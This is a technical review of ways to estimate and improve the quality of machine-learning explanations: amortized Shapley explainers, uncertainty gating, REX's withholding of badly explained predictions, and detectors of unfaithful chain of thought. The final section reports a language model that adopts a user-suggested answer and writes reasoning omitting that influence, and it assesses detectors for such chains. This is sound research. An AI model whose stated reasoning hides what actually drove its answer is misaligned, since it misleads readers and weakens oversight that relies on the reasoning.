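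A faster approach is to train a network to predict the attributions in a single pass, which researchers call amortized explanation. In the text version from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a pretrained language model turns each word into a vector, and a linear layer turns each vector into a score. The network is trained to match sampled Shapley values. This training is worthwhile only for someone who needs many explanations of the same model, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026) notes that few people outside industry do.

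These low-compute explainers are sometimes inaccurate. For one restaurant review that a model had classified as negative, the reference method identified "not amazing" as a reason, but the low-compute explainer did not.

### Predicting the size of the error

That review is an example from *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024), which describes a system that looks for bad guesses and uses extra computation only on them. The references were KernelSHAP attributions, which took more than 8,000 model runs per explanation for text. Computing them for 4,000 texts took 19 to 20 hours on one graphics processor, or about 17 seconds per text. The researchers therefore used the references only for evaluation and trained the meta-predictor on sampled attributions that took less computation.

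The main score, learned uncertainty, comes from a small network that sees only the input. Its training target is the mean squared error (MSE) between the cheap explanation A(x) and the sampled one M(x), averaged over the features. The network s is the one that minimizes

Σ [ s(x) − MSE(A(x), M(x)) ]²

over the training inputs. This is the usual recipe with a number in place of a right/wrong mark, except that the inputs are the same ones that the cheap explainer learned from.

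Sampled attributions also contain noise, which inflates the target. If the noise averages out to zero and is independent of the cheap explainer's error, the expected target is

error of the cheap explanation + error of the sampled explanation

If the cheap explanation has an error of .02 and the sampled one an error of .03, the network will learn to predict their sum, .05. This doesn't change the ranking if sampling is equally noisy for every input. Otherwise, the score may flag inputs whose explanations are hard to estimate by sampling instead of inputs that the cheap explainer gets wrong.

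To compute the second score, deep uncertainty, Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained the fast explainer 20 times from different random starting points, measured the variance of the 20 attributions for each feature, and averaged it over the features. The score needs no sampled explanations beyond those used to train the explainer, although it does require running all 20 networks. Inputs with high scores are probably difficult, but networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, which keeps the score low.

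A high value of either score means that the explanation is probably inaccurate, whereas a high trust score means the opposite. The operator chooses a coverage, such as 80%, and sets the threshold at the value that 80% of calibration inputs fall below. This determines how many explanations need more work, but it does not limit how inaccurate the accepted ones can be.

Coverage can also follow from a budget. If sampling takes n runs and the cheap explainer counts as one, the average cost at coverage α is α + (1 − α)(n + 1). Setting this equal to a budget of N runs gives

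α = (n + 1 − N) / n

With the 145 runs above and a budget of 30 per explanation, coverage is 116/145, or 80%.

### Blending two imperfect explanations

For a flagged input, the system computes a sampled explanation and then mixes it with the cheap one, since both contain some information. Suppose the cheap explanation gives two features attributions of (0.8, 0.1), the sampled one gives (0.4, 0.5), and the weight on the cheap one is 0.25. The blend is

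0.25 × (0.8, 0.1) + 0.75 × (0.4, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.4)

The first feature comes out ahead, as it did in the cheap explanation, but only narrowly.

To choose the weight, Monteiro Paes and colleagues group calibration inputs with similar uncertainty scores and find the weight that works best for each group. They judge the blend against a second sampled explanation, M′. Comparing it with the first would always favor a weight of zero, because the first sample matches itself perfectly. The best weight λ has a simple formula:

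λ = Σ (M − M′)·(M − A) / Σ ‖A − M‖²

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the second sample in the example is (0.5, 0.4), the top of the fraction is (−0.1)(−0.4) + (0.1)(0.4) = 0.08, the bottom is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and the weight is 0.25. A single second sample is too noisy to rely on, which is why the sums cover a whole group of inputs.

If the sampling noise is independent and averages to zero, the formula approaches σ²/(σ² + b²), where σ² is the average error of the sampled explanations and b² is the average error of the cheap ones. A weight of 0.25 therefore means that the cheap explanations have three times the error of the sampled ones. The error of the blend is σ²b²/(σ² + b²), which is smaller than either error. For example, if the sampled explanations have an error of 0.01 and the cheap ones have an error of 0.03, the blend has an error of 0.0075.

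### How well the scores find bad explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the system on two tabular datasets and two text datasets. Adult has 12 features for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and News has 58 for predicting whether an article will be shared widely. The text datasets were Yelp reviews, classified as positive or negative, and Toxigen, a set of toxic and harmless statements. The base models were small by current standards, including a version of BERT for Yelp and a version of RoBERTa for Toxigen. The researchers used 4,000 inputs from each dataset, a quarter of them for testing.

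The table's first two columns of numbers give the rank correlation between each score and the cheap explanation's actual error, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The last two, from an earlier version of the paper, give the average error when the system accepts every cheap explanation and when it accepts only half.

| Dataset | Deep uncertainty | Learned uncertainty | Error, all accepted | Error, half accepted |
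|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | .50 | .69 | .014 | .003 |
| News | .43 | .23 | .032 | .025 |
| Yelp | .55 | .77 | .11 | .07 |
| Toxigen | .69 | .93 | .032 | .007 |

Learned uncertainty needs one small network instead of 20 explainers, and it gave a better ranking than deep uncertainty on three of the four datasets. Its ranking was nearly perfect on Toxigen but much worse than deep uncertainty's on News, possibly because attributions for 58 features are noisier to sample, though the experiments do not test this.

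Ranking explanations by mean squared error favors those with small attributions. Suppose the reference attributions for two features are (.8, .4) and the fast explainer gives (.6, .3). The order and proportions are right, but the error is .025. If the reference attributions are (.04, .02) and the fast explainer gives (.02, .04), the order is wrong but the error is only .0004. A meta-predictor could therefore score well partly by predicting which inputs have large attributions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some explanations with high error still ranked the features well, and that accepting the explanations with the lowest predicted error did not always keep those with the best rankings.

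The difference matters because many users look mainly at which words rank highest. On Yelp, the average rank correlation between the low-compute explanations and the references was only about .2, and it rose to more than .3 when the system improved a fifth of the explanations. Even a perfect detector of large errors would have left users with many explanations that ranked the words very differently from the references.

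Blending a low-compute explanation with a sampled one worked better than replacing it, even on Adult and Yelp, where sampled explanations were more accurate on average. On News and Toxigen, sampled explanations were less accurate, so replacing the low-compute ones increased the errors, while blending still reduced them.

Recomputing a fifth of the explanations on Yelp also reduced the error of the worst 5% by about 30%, and the reduction was larger on Adult and News. On Toxigen, the system did better with an average of 1,000 runs per explanation than plain sampling did with about 6,000.

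### Judging an explanation before computing it

Training learned uncertainty requires computing explanations and measuring their errors. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose a score that needs no explanations. They set a threshold on the base model's epistemic uncertainty, the part of its uncertainty that comes from too little training data of a certain kind. An operator could skip explanations for inputs above the threshold, or use a more thorough method for them.

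They estimated this uncertainty as the variance in predictions across several versions of the base model. A random forest already consists of many versions, in this case 100 trees. For a neural network, they used 50 runs with random parts switched off, and for logistic regression, 20 models fitted to resampled data. Two gradient-boosting models had no low-compute equivalent, so the estimate came from a separate random forest.

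The main experiments used four tabular datasets with 7 to 16 features each: Wine Quality, Dry Bean, Rice and Ecoli (the locations of proteins in a cell). A further test used photographs of tomato leaves. The explanation methods included SHAP (Shapley values), LIME and two gradient-based methods.

Mikriukov and colleagues explained an input, added noise to it, explained the noisy input, and checked whether the features kept their order of importance. They used no reference explanations. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The Rice dataset has seven features and therefore 21 pairs. If the noise reverses three of them, τ is (18 − 3)/21, or .71.

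They report strong negative correlations between uncertainty and stability, mostly below −.6 and exactly −1.0 for the leaf photographs. For each kind of noise, they averaged uncertainty and stability over up to 100 inputs at each of seven strengths, then correlated the seven pairs of averages. Stronger noise usually makes a model less certain and its explanations less stable, so the correlation could be −1.0 even if uncertainty didn't predict which explanations were unstable at a given strength. One type of deliberate attack had only three strengths, so a correlation of −1.0 would occur by chance one time in six.

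Tests on individual inputs provide better evidence. At each of the three noise strengths tested on Wine, Bean and Rice, explanations were most stable for the third of inputs with the lowest uncertainty and much less stable for the third with the highest.

In another test, with a random forest as the base model, they combined 500 inputs at ten noise strengths and counted an explanation as stable if τ was at least .7. The first and last columns of figures below follow from the precision and recall they report.

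| Dataset | Stable, nothing skipped | Stable after skipping 10% | Stable after skipping 50% | Stable among the skipped 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 65% | 65% | 74% | 62% |
| Bean | 81% | 89% | 99.6% | 11% |
| Rice | 88% | 94% | 100% | 33% |

On Bean, the most uncertain tenth of the inputs were the ones with unstable explanations. On Wine, the explanations for the most uncertain tenth were barely less stable than the rest, so skipping those inputs achieved almost nothing. Skipping half of the Wine inputs helped a little but discarded 43% of the stable explanations.

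An operator can partly predict whether an uncertainty threshold will separate good explanations from bad ones without testing any explanations. No threshold will work if the model is about equally uncertain on every input. Mikriukov and colleagues measure how much uncertainty varies between inputs by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. For the random forests, this ratio was 1.57 on Bean, 1.44 on Rice and only 0.50 on Wine.

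### What skipping saves

The cost of gating relative to explaining every input is

q = m/d + (1 − ν)

where m is the number of model runs needed to estimate the uncertainty, d the number needed for one explanation (in this formula, not the number of features), and ν the share of inputs that the system skips. A neural network with LIME needs 50 runs for the uncertainty and 5,000 for an explanation. If the system skips 30% of inputs, q = 50/5,000 + 0.7 = 0.71. For 1,000 inputs, this means 3.55 million runs instead of 5 million.

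Nearly all of the saving comes from explaining fewer inputs. Skipping 30% at random would give a q of 0.70 and take slightly less computation than the gate. The gate is therefore only worth using if the explanations that remain are better than a random selection. It can also increase the total computation if m/d is greater than ν. With an explanation method that takes 100 runs, for example, the system would have to skip more than half of the inputs to save any computation.

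For the case in the formula, the improvement was small. With LIME and a neural network, skipping 30% of the inputs raised average stability from .635 to .669 on Bean and from .751 to .787 on Rice. On Wine, stability fell from .747 to .729 and kept falling as the system skipped more inputs. Mikriukov and colleagues describe the Wine result as nearly constant, which is reasonable for such a small change, but skipping inputs at random would have done no worse.

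The gains were larger for random forests with TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values quickly. Skipping 30% raised stability from .821 to .908 on Bean and from .879 to .947 on Rice. But Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may not be worth the added complexity, because TreeSHAP takes so little compute.

### Stability is not accuracy

TreeSHAP also shows why stability is a doubtful proxy for accuracy. It computes Shapley values for trees exactly, so when its attributions change under noise, they correctly reflect a change in how the model treats the input.

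This weakens the case for spending more computation on uncertain inputs, a use that Mikriukov and colleagues propose but do not test. More samples reduce sampling error, but they cannot make an explanation stable if the exact attributions are unstable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this problem because they measure the distance to a reference, and extra samples reduce that distance.

Mikriukov and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly, by replacing the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measuring the change in the prediction's log-odds. The change was larger for inputs with low uncertainty, which they take as evidence that those explanations are more faithful. But low uncertainty tends to accompany extreme predictions, because a random forest's trees cannot disagree much when their average is .99, and extreme predictions have more room to change. Moving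 a probability from .99 to .5 changes the log-odds by 4.6, while moving it from .6 to .5 changes them by only 0.4. Two equally faithful explanations could therefore produce very different results. A fairer comparison would divide each change by the largest change that replacing the same number of features could produce.

In a third test, they added columns of random numbers to the data, retrained the models and measured how much of the attribution went to the original features. The share was higher for inputs with low uncertainty. But if a model uses a random column for a prediction, an explanation that attributes the prediction partly to that column is faithful. The test therefore shows that the models relied on more sensible features when their uncertainty was low, but it doesn't show whether the explanations were more faithful.

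### What the reference leaves out

Agreement with a reference has a similar limitation, because the reference may not contain the information users want about the model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this. They call an explanation "higher-quality" if it is close to the reference, and cite earlier studies for the reference's usefulness. In one check on the models, they deleted the words with the highest attributions and measured how far accuracy dropped. Recomputing more explanations made the drop larger, which supports the reference, but deletion has its own weaknesses.

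The meaning of v(S) depends on what the model receives in place of the missing features. For example, suppose a model's risk score is a person's age divided by 100. For a 50-year-old, the Shapley value of age is 0.5 if a missing age is replaced with zero, but 0 if it is replaced with the average age and that average is also 50. Both values are exact, so a fast explainer that learned to output either one would have no error against its own reference. However, a user who saw the 0 might wrongly conclude that age makes no difference.

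*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods like SHAP whose attributions add up to the change in output and, for a sum of two models, equal the sum of the two models' attributions. For the kinds of functions that neural networks can represent, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including whether it relies on a spurious feature. The paper recommends stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether age matters in the example, one would change the age and look at the score.

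Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight definitions of a missing feature. They trained a low-compute explainer for each and checked it against a KernelSHAP reference with the same definition. They showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 decisions about whether cases were risky.

Agreement with the reference did not reliably predict which definitions helped these people. For two of the eight definitions, the low-compute explainer picked the same most important feature as its reference about 90% of the time, the highest rate, but participants rated those two the least clear. The definition they found clearest had a rate of 82%. No definition measurably improved the accuracy of their decisions, but three raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by about 50%. Hong and Roth's volunteers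 also gained more confidence than accuracy from written explanations.

Rankings can also agree even when the numbers are wrong. *EXPOSURE* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of agents trained by reinforcement learning, compares its rankings with those from exact Shapley values. The paper cautions that a match does not show that the agent's learned beliefs or variance estimates are calibrated.

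### A confident model with a bad reason

Gating works worst when a model is confident for a bad reason, as with the classifier that separated huskies from wolves by their backgrounds. If nearly all the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow, every version of the classifier will learn to associate snow with wolves and will label a husky in snow as a wolf. Their disagreement will be low and the explanation will probably be stable, so the gate will accept it.

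If the explanation points to the snow, the gate is right to accept it, and a careful user will see that the prediction is unreliable. A less careful user may take the gate's approval as support for the prediction. The outcome is worse when the explanation is wrong too. A gate that uses its thorough method only for uncertain inputs will use the faster one on this image. If the faster method attributes the prediction to the animal, the user will see a confident answer with a sensible explanation and have no reason to suspect either.

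The test with random columns does not cover this case. A random column has no connection to the label, so different versions of a model tend to use it differently, which raises the measured uncertainty. But snow does predict the label in the training photographs, and the versions use it similarly.

The gate can also fail when its uncertainty estimate comes from a substitute model. Mikriukov and colleagues warn that a random forest may have low uncertainty where the gradient-boosting model it stands in for does not. The forest might also not use a misleading feature that the gradient-boosting model depends on.

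Learned uncertainty could detect when a fast explainer's output omits the snow, if its training data included similar errors and the sampled explanations were accurate in those cases. It would still give a good score to an accurate explanation of a bad prediction. To flag the prediction itself, a meta-predictor would need to learn from labels for the predictions or people's ratings of the explanations.

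## Withholding a prediction that cannot be explained well

Most people would object to a "wolf" prediction if they saw that it was based on the snow in the background, however confident the classifier was. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) train a meta-predictor on objections of this kind. Their method, REX, scores each explanation. If the score is too low, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and hands the case over.

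The rule has the same form as Chow's, but the score concerns the explanation, so REX can withhold a prediction that is almost certainly right. Stradiotti and colleagues justify this by noting that some laws require an explanation and that a poor explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong prediction.

### Inputs, labels and threshold

The meta-predictor is a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups of points. Its inputs are every feature's attribution, one measure of the explanation's stability and one of its faithfulness. They do not include the case itself or the base model's prediction.

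Stradiotti and colleagues measure stability by running the explanation method ten times on the same input and averaging the correlation between the results. Their main method, KernelSHAP, relies on random samples, so its explanations can differ between runs. Keeping the input unchanged avoids the main weakness of Mikriukov and colleagues' noise test, which is that it can penalize accurate explanations.

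Faithfulness combines two tests. The first alters the features whose attribution is zero and records the average change in the predicted probability, a. The second does the same for the features with nonzero attributions, which gives b. The two parts of the score are

sufficiency = e^(−a), necessity = 1 − e^(−b)

and faithfulness is their harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. If a is .1 and b is .4, sufficiency is .90, necessity is .33 and faithfulness is .48. The formula only distinguishes zero from nonzero attributions, so an explanation could get the size and sign of every nonzero attribution wrong without lowering its score.

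For training, an explanation counts as good only if it is faithful, stable and plausible. In the main experiments, the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10% of explanations on each dataset fail automatically. Judgments of plausibility have to come from people or from something that imitates them.

Raters can also flag individual features whose attributions look wrong, and REX uses the flags to create extra training examples. Suppose a rater approves the explanation of a loan decision but flags the attribution for the applicant's postcode. REX makes 5, 10 or 20 copies of the example with the same label and adds random noise only to the postcode's attribution, so the SVM learns that the rater's approval did not depend on it. If the rater rejects the explanation because of the postcode, REX adds the noise to the unflagged features instead, so the SVM learns that the postcode was the problem.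 The copies keep the original faithfulness score, although the altered attributions might be more or less faithful. This step raised the average AUROC across five datasets by only about .02.

An operator can set the threshold to withhold as many cases as people have time to handle, or to withhold the same share of cases as had bad explanations in the training data. Neither choice limits how many bad explanations are accepted. The experiments withheld between 1% and 25% of cases, but bad explanations made up at least 27% of every dataset and 60% of one. In that dataset, withholding 25% of cases would leave 35 bad explanations among every 75 accepted, even if the ranking were perfect.

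### Confident predictions with bad explanations

The five-dataset comparison used linear SVMs as base models and a fixed rule in place of the raters. It compared REX with the base model's confidence, the distance of a case from the training data, the distance of an explanation from earlier explanations, and an adapted version of PASTA, a model that learns to imitate people's ratings of explanations. The table gives the AUROC for separating good explanations from bad ones.

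| Prediction | Bad explanations | Best rival | REX without flags | REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 33% | .62 | .63 | .67 |
| Asleep or awake | 60% | .62 | .75 | .77 |
| Gender (CelebA) | 33% | .75 | .90 | .90 |
| Income (Adult) | 27% | .68 | .91 | .94 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 43% | .75 | .96 | .99 |

Confidence scored .62 on the breast cancer data and .58 on the income data, but .24 on the sleep data. So in pairs of one good and one bad explanation from the sleep data, the bad one belonged to the more confident prediction about three times out of four. Confidence was strongly but inversely related to the quality of explanations on this dataset, although Stradiotti and colleagues describe the relationship as only weak. Ranking the least confident predictions first would have scored .76, practically the same as REX. An operator would need some marked explanations to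 discover the reversal, but far fewer than REX needs. The reversal was weaker but still present when LIME produced the explanations (.37).

The likely cause is the definition of a plausible explanation. The cutoffs for faithfulness and stability can account for at most 20 of the 60 percentage points of bad explanations, so at least 40 points must have failed on plausibility. An explanation counted as plausible only if it gave nonzero attributions to at least three of four ratios between brain-wave frequencies that help doctors tell sleep from waking. The experiments do not test why so many failed, but the base model had only 100 training examples and may have learned to rely on other features. If it did, explanations of its most confident predictions could easily give these ratios zero attribution.

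It would also explain why the result does not contradict the finding by Mikriukov and colleagues that explanations were usually more stable when the model was less uncertain. They did not measure plausibility, and they estimated uncertainty from disagreement between versions of a model, not from its class probabilities.

### How much of the result is built in

In the simulation, the label is determined entirely by numbers the meta-predictor already has. Two of the three criteria are cutoffs on the faithfulness and stability scores, and the third, plausibility, is calculated from the attributions. For each dataset, Stradiotti and colleagues listed features that should matter and features that should not. They called an explanation plausible if more than half of the listed features had the expected attribution, meaning nonzero for features that should matter and zero for the rest.

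For COMPAS, the list contained only sex and race, neither of which should matter. With two features, "more than half" means both, so an explanation counted as plausible exactly when sex and race each had an attribution of zero. An SVM learned this rule from several hundred examples, with an AUROC of .99. Most of the competing methods had no access to the labels, so they could not learn it.

Changing the cutoffs supports this reading. REX's average AUROC was .82 when the worst 5% of explanations on each measurement were automatically labeled bad, .85 with a 10% cutoff, and .90 with 20%. It did not fall on any dataset as the cutoff rose. REX did better as more of the bad labels came directly from its own inputs, though having more bad examples to learn from may also have helped.

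Stradiotti and colleagues also tested versions that used faithfulness, stability or plausibility alone. REX beat the best of these, the plausibility version, by an average of at least 13%. But the plausibility version had no information about two of the three criteria in the test labels, so it was bound to do somewhat worse. On the breast cancer data with the 20% cutoff, ranking explanations by measured faithfulness matched REX at .75. On the sleep data with the 5% cutoff, the plausibility version beat REX, .77 to .73. Combining the three criteria is still useful to an operator who does not know in advance which one will cause most of the failures.

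A more demanding test replaced the plausibility rule with ratings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, which scored each explanation from 1 to 5 based on the features' values and attributions. REX's AUROC fell from .99 to .70 on COMPAS and from .94 to .71 on income, but rose from .77 to .87 on the sleep data. The labels still included faithfulness and stability, so these figures still reflect some of the built-in advantage.

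The language model's ratings could depend on details of the case, such as how many earlier offences a person had, but REX received only the attributions. When Stradiotti and colleagues added the case to REX's inputs, the AUROC on COMPAS fell from .99 to .76, and they conclude that explanations alone are often enough. However, that experiment used the simulated labels, which ignore the case by design, so the extra inputs could only add noise. People have good reason to consider the case when they judge an explanation.

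### What soccer fans thought of the explanations

To get real ratings, Stradiotti and colleagues chose a model of "expected goals", the probability that a shot in soccer will score. They trained it on 21,337 shots from four European leagues and explained its predictions for 1,050 shots from the Italian league. The model used five features, including the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position, all visible in a diagram of the players.

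The 175 participants both watched and played soccer. Each judged 30 shots, which gave every explanation five ratings. Participants first said how far they agreed with the predicted probability. They then rated the explanation on a separate image and could flag features that seemed misused. Explanations with an average rating below 3 out of 5 counted as bad. These had an average of 1.8 flagged features, compared with 0.7 for the good ones.

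REX had an AUROC of .64 on these ratings, compared with .53 for the adapted version of PASTA, .46 for confidence and .39 for the distance of a shot from the training data. REX averaged .85 in the main simulation, so its lead over guessing was about two-fifths as large on human ratings. This comparison is rough because the task and the base model also changed.

Even the .64 comes from favorable conditions. Stradiotti and colleagues dropped 26 participants, for example for failing attention checks, and removed explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly, which left 718 of the 1,050 explanations. A system in use would also have to score the disputed ones, which may have no right answer. The standard deviation over ten random splits of the data was .05. The paper reports a statistically significant lead over the rivals, but the ten splits reuse the same 718 explanations, so the test probably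 overstates how certain the result is.

One of the simple scores was again informative when reversed, since ranking the most unusual shots first would have scored .61, not far below REX. People apparently preferred the explanations for shots unlike the training data, where many methods assume explanations will be worst.

This was the only test on real people's judgments, and its labels consisted only of those judgments. Stradiotti and colleagues designed REX for labels that combine real ratings with measured faithfulness, but they have not tested it on such labels.

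### The price of silence

Withholding a prediction with a bad explanation makes sense when nobody could use the prediction without a good one. A lender that has to state its reasons for refusing credit, for example, gains little from a refusal it cannot explain. Withholding also makes sense when the explanation accurately reveals a bad reason for the prediction. If an explanation correctly shows that a model's estimate of reoffending depends on race, the problem is with the estimate.

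In other cases, the user loses a prediction that was probably right. The loss could be large on data like the sleep recordings, where the confident predictions have the worse explanations. Suppose a base model makes 60 confident predictions, 54 of them right, and 40 unsure ones, 24 of them right, for an overall accuracy of 78%. If the system withholds 30 of the confident predictions because their explanations are poor, about 27 of those withheld would be right. Of the 70 predictions left, 51 would be right, so users would see better explanations, but accuracy would fall to 73%.

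Stradiotti and colleagues suggest combining REX with an ordinary method that withholds uncertain predictions. In this example, also withholding 30 of the unsure predictions would raise accuracy to about 83% but reduce coverage to 40%. Withholding only those 30 would give 86% accuracy at 70% coverage. The reported results include how many bad explanations each method let through but not the accuracy of the accepted predictions, so they do not show how often users would face this choice with real data.

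*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the system keeps the prediction but rejects the attributions when epistemic uncertainty is high. It also shows the user a warning that the model lacks training on similar cases. This gives the user a reason for caution without reducing prediction coverage. It would not catch a confident prediction made for a bad reason, which is where REX is most useful.

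The best response also depends on why an explanation failed. An unstable explanation may only need more samples, since REX's experiments used just 100 per explanation. A plausible but unfaithful one gives little evidence about whether the prediction is right, so the system could drop the explanation and keep the prediction. A faithful but implausible one is a reason to doubt the prediction. REX combines these failures in one score and treats them alike.

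### Human approval as a stand-in for truth

The soccer fans rated whether an explanation was "consistent with how you would explain the predicted probability of scoring". Their ratings measure plausibility, because a person can't tell from a diagram of a shot whether the model used the goalkeeper's position as the explanation describes.

Ratings like these can still help indicate whether a prediction is right. In *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), people who were labeling data for a model also rated its explanations, and their average ratings differed between its correct and incorrect predictions. Some of that difference could come from people giving lower ratings to the explanation of any prediction they disagreed with. Stradiotti and colleagues put their two rating questions on separate images to reduce this effect. The earlier study also discusses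 people who agree with a prediction but object to its explanation, a judgment that a score based on correctness alone would miss.

Training only on approval can penalize accurate explanations. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending uses race, but the explanation method draws too few samples and gives race an attribution of zero. Under the COMPAS rule, this explanation would count as plausible, so the system would show the prediction. If a better method then correctly reported the influence of race, the system would withhold the prediction. A developer could therefore increase coverage by choosing an explanation method that produces more zeros, without changing the model. The danger of a convincing but wrong explanation is greatest for people who cannot check the answer themselves. *Believing without Seeing*, by He, Srinivasan and colleagues, discusses blind and low-vision users, who may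 believe a wrong description of a picture because the explanation is convincing. The paper proposes scoring the explanations, partly on their fidelity to the picture.

Requiring faithfulness as well should help, because altering race would change the prediction even though race's attribution was zero. But the omission would barely change REX's faithfulness score. In the example above, the features with zero attributions changed the probability by .1 on average, and the score was .48 instead of the .50 it would have been if they had made no difference. The cutoff also fails only the worst 10% of explanations on each dataset, so if half of them were seriously unfaithful, most of those would still pass.

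The SVM adds another weakness because it produces a single score, in which very plausible attributions may outweigh poor faithfulness. An operator could avoid this by setting a fixed minimum for measured faithfulness and using the learned score only for plausibility. The system already computes the faithfulness of every new explanation, so it doesn't need to learn that part of the rule from examples. Stradiotti and colleagues compared REX with versions that used one criterion each, but not with this simpler combination. The combination would also need a faithfulness measure that accounts for the size and sign of attributions and is more sensitive to important omissions from an explanation.

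## Chain of thought: detecting stated reasoning that did not produce the answer

Omissions are also a problem in chain of thought, the steps that a language model writes before its answer. A model can reach an answer one way and write down a different justification. Such a chain is called unfaithful, and it can mislead people, who often read the steps as a record of how the model reached its answer.

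*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B answered E to an algebra problem. When the prompt added that the user thought the answer was B, the model wrote a smooth derivation of B, which was correct, and never mentioned the suggestion. A reader who saw only the second chain would have no reason to doubt it. The chain might still help someone predict the model's other answers, but it apparently leaves out what led to this one.

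### Judging one chain at a time

Most earlier research measured how often a model's chains are unfaithful overall. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, test whether a detector can judge a single chain. The detector reads a question q and a chain C, and returns

f(q, C) = 1 if the chain is unfaithful, 0 if it is faithful.

The paper uses 100 questions each from LogiQA (logic), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra), and 78 biomedical questions from HLE, a very difficult exam. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. The paper reports 1,183 annotated chains of thought, 389 of them unfaithful.

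Two specialists in language-model reasoning labeled every chain independently. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, checked each other's labels, and discarded any case they could not settle. They were instructed to ignore whether the answer was right, so a chain full of mistakes could still count as faithful.

The annotators looked for two kinds of problem. In post-hoc reasoning, which made up 42% of the unfaithful chains, the steps justify an answer the model seems to have already chosen, for example by arguing for only one option. The other 58% were spurious chains, in which the steps have gaps, contradict each other or have little to do with the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step.

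Shen and colleagues compared eleven methods. Two were baselines, random guessing and the fluency of the text. Five changed the chain of thought or the order of the answer options, for example by inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. Two used the model's probabilities for the words it wrote. The last two used another language model to judge the chain, either step by step or as a whole.

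They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags. The whole-chain judge had the highest F1 in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. These are its scores, out of 100:

| Base model | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | AQuA | HLE (biomedical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
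| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 52.6 | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7 | 50.9 | 41.6 | 42.5 |

The step-by-step judge won in two of the other three cases, but it usually did worse because it penalizes mistakes, even though a chain with a mistake can be faithful. In the remaining case, Gemini on HLE, removing steps scored 66.7. The sample there was probably tiny, since the accuracies of all five altering methods are multiples of 1/14. Inserting mistakes also did fairly well on AQuA, with 66.7 for Llama, because each step in an algebra solution usually feeds into the next.

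Shen and colleagues infer from the lower rows that stronger models write more deceptively plausible chains. F1 alone can't show this, because it falls when unfaithful chains are rarer, as they were for the stronger models. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unfaithful chains and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones. Its F1 is 76 if 40% of the chains are unfaithful, but only 55 if 15% are. Cohen's kappa, which measures the judge's agreement with the annotators beyond chance, was higher for GPT-4o-mini's chains than for Llama's on LogiQA (.59 against .46) but lower on AQuA (.46 against .63).

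### Right answers and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues reanalyzed a later release of the benchmark and found that unfaithful chains often end in wrong answers. The two versions contain different numbers of chains:

| Answer | Faithful (paper) | Unfaithful (paper) | Faithful (release) | Unfaithful (release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 605 | 185 | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 281 | 233 |

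In the released data, 69% of the unfaithful chains have wrong answers, but in the paper's count only 52% do. Calling a chain unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong gives an AUROC of about .70 on the released data, at least as good as any of the automatic metrics that Angdembay and colleagues tried. This rule can't be used as a detector because it requires the answer key, but it shows that a metric can score well on unfaithful reasoning by detecting only wrong answers, which predictors of correctness already do.

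They therefore tested the detectors separately on right and wrong answers, so that a detector couldn't raise its score by distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating faithful chains from unfaithful ones.

| Detector | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal (reversed) | .667 | .530 |
| Changes in the answer's probabilities between steps (reversed) | .659 | .481 |
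| Number of unsupported steps | .626 | .541 |
| Number of steps | .622 | .547 |
| Language-model judge | .830 | .679 |

For the third row, a smaller language model checked whether each step followed from the question and the earlier steps. This metric did only slightly better than counting the steps, and the share of unsupported steps, which removes the effect of length, did no better than chance.

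The metrics scored between .63 and .67 on right answers, but none was detectably above chance on wrong answers. The test included 270 wrong answers, too few to rule out a small effect, since the confidence interval for step removal reaches .598.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the question, the options and the chain but not the correct answer, and scored each chain from 0 to 100. The judge's figures come from all 1,303 chains in the release, while the metrics' figures come from the 633 chains for which every metric was available, all from the two open models. On those 633, the judge scored .832 on right answers and .635 on wrong ones, so its advantage over the metrics on wrong answers is smaller than the table suggests. When Angdembay and colleagues analyzed each base model's chains separately, the judge scored .60 to .66 on wrong answers.

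The drop also varied by subject. The judge's score fell from .905 on right answers to .880 on wrong ones on AQuA, and from .799 to .624 on LogiQA. Algebra may be easier because a judge can check each line. In other subjects, a sincere mistake and a rationalized one can both look like bad reasoning.

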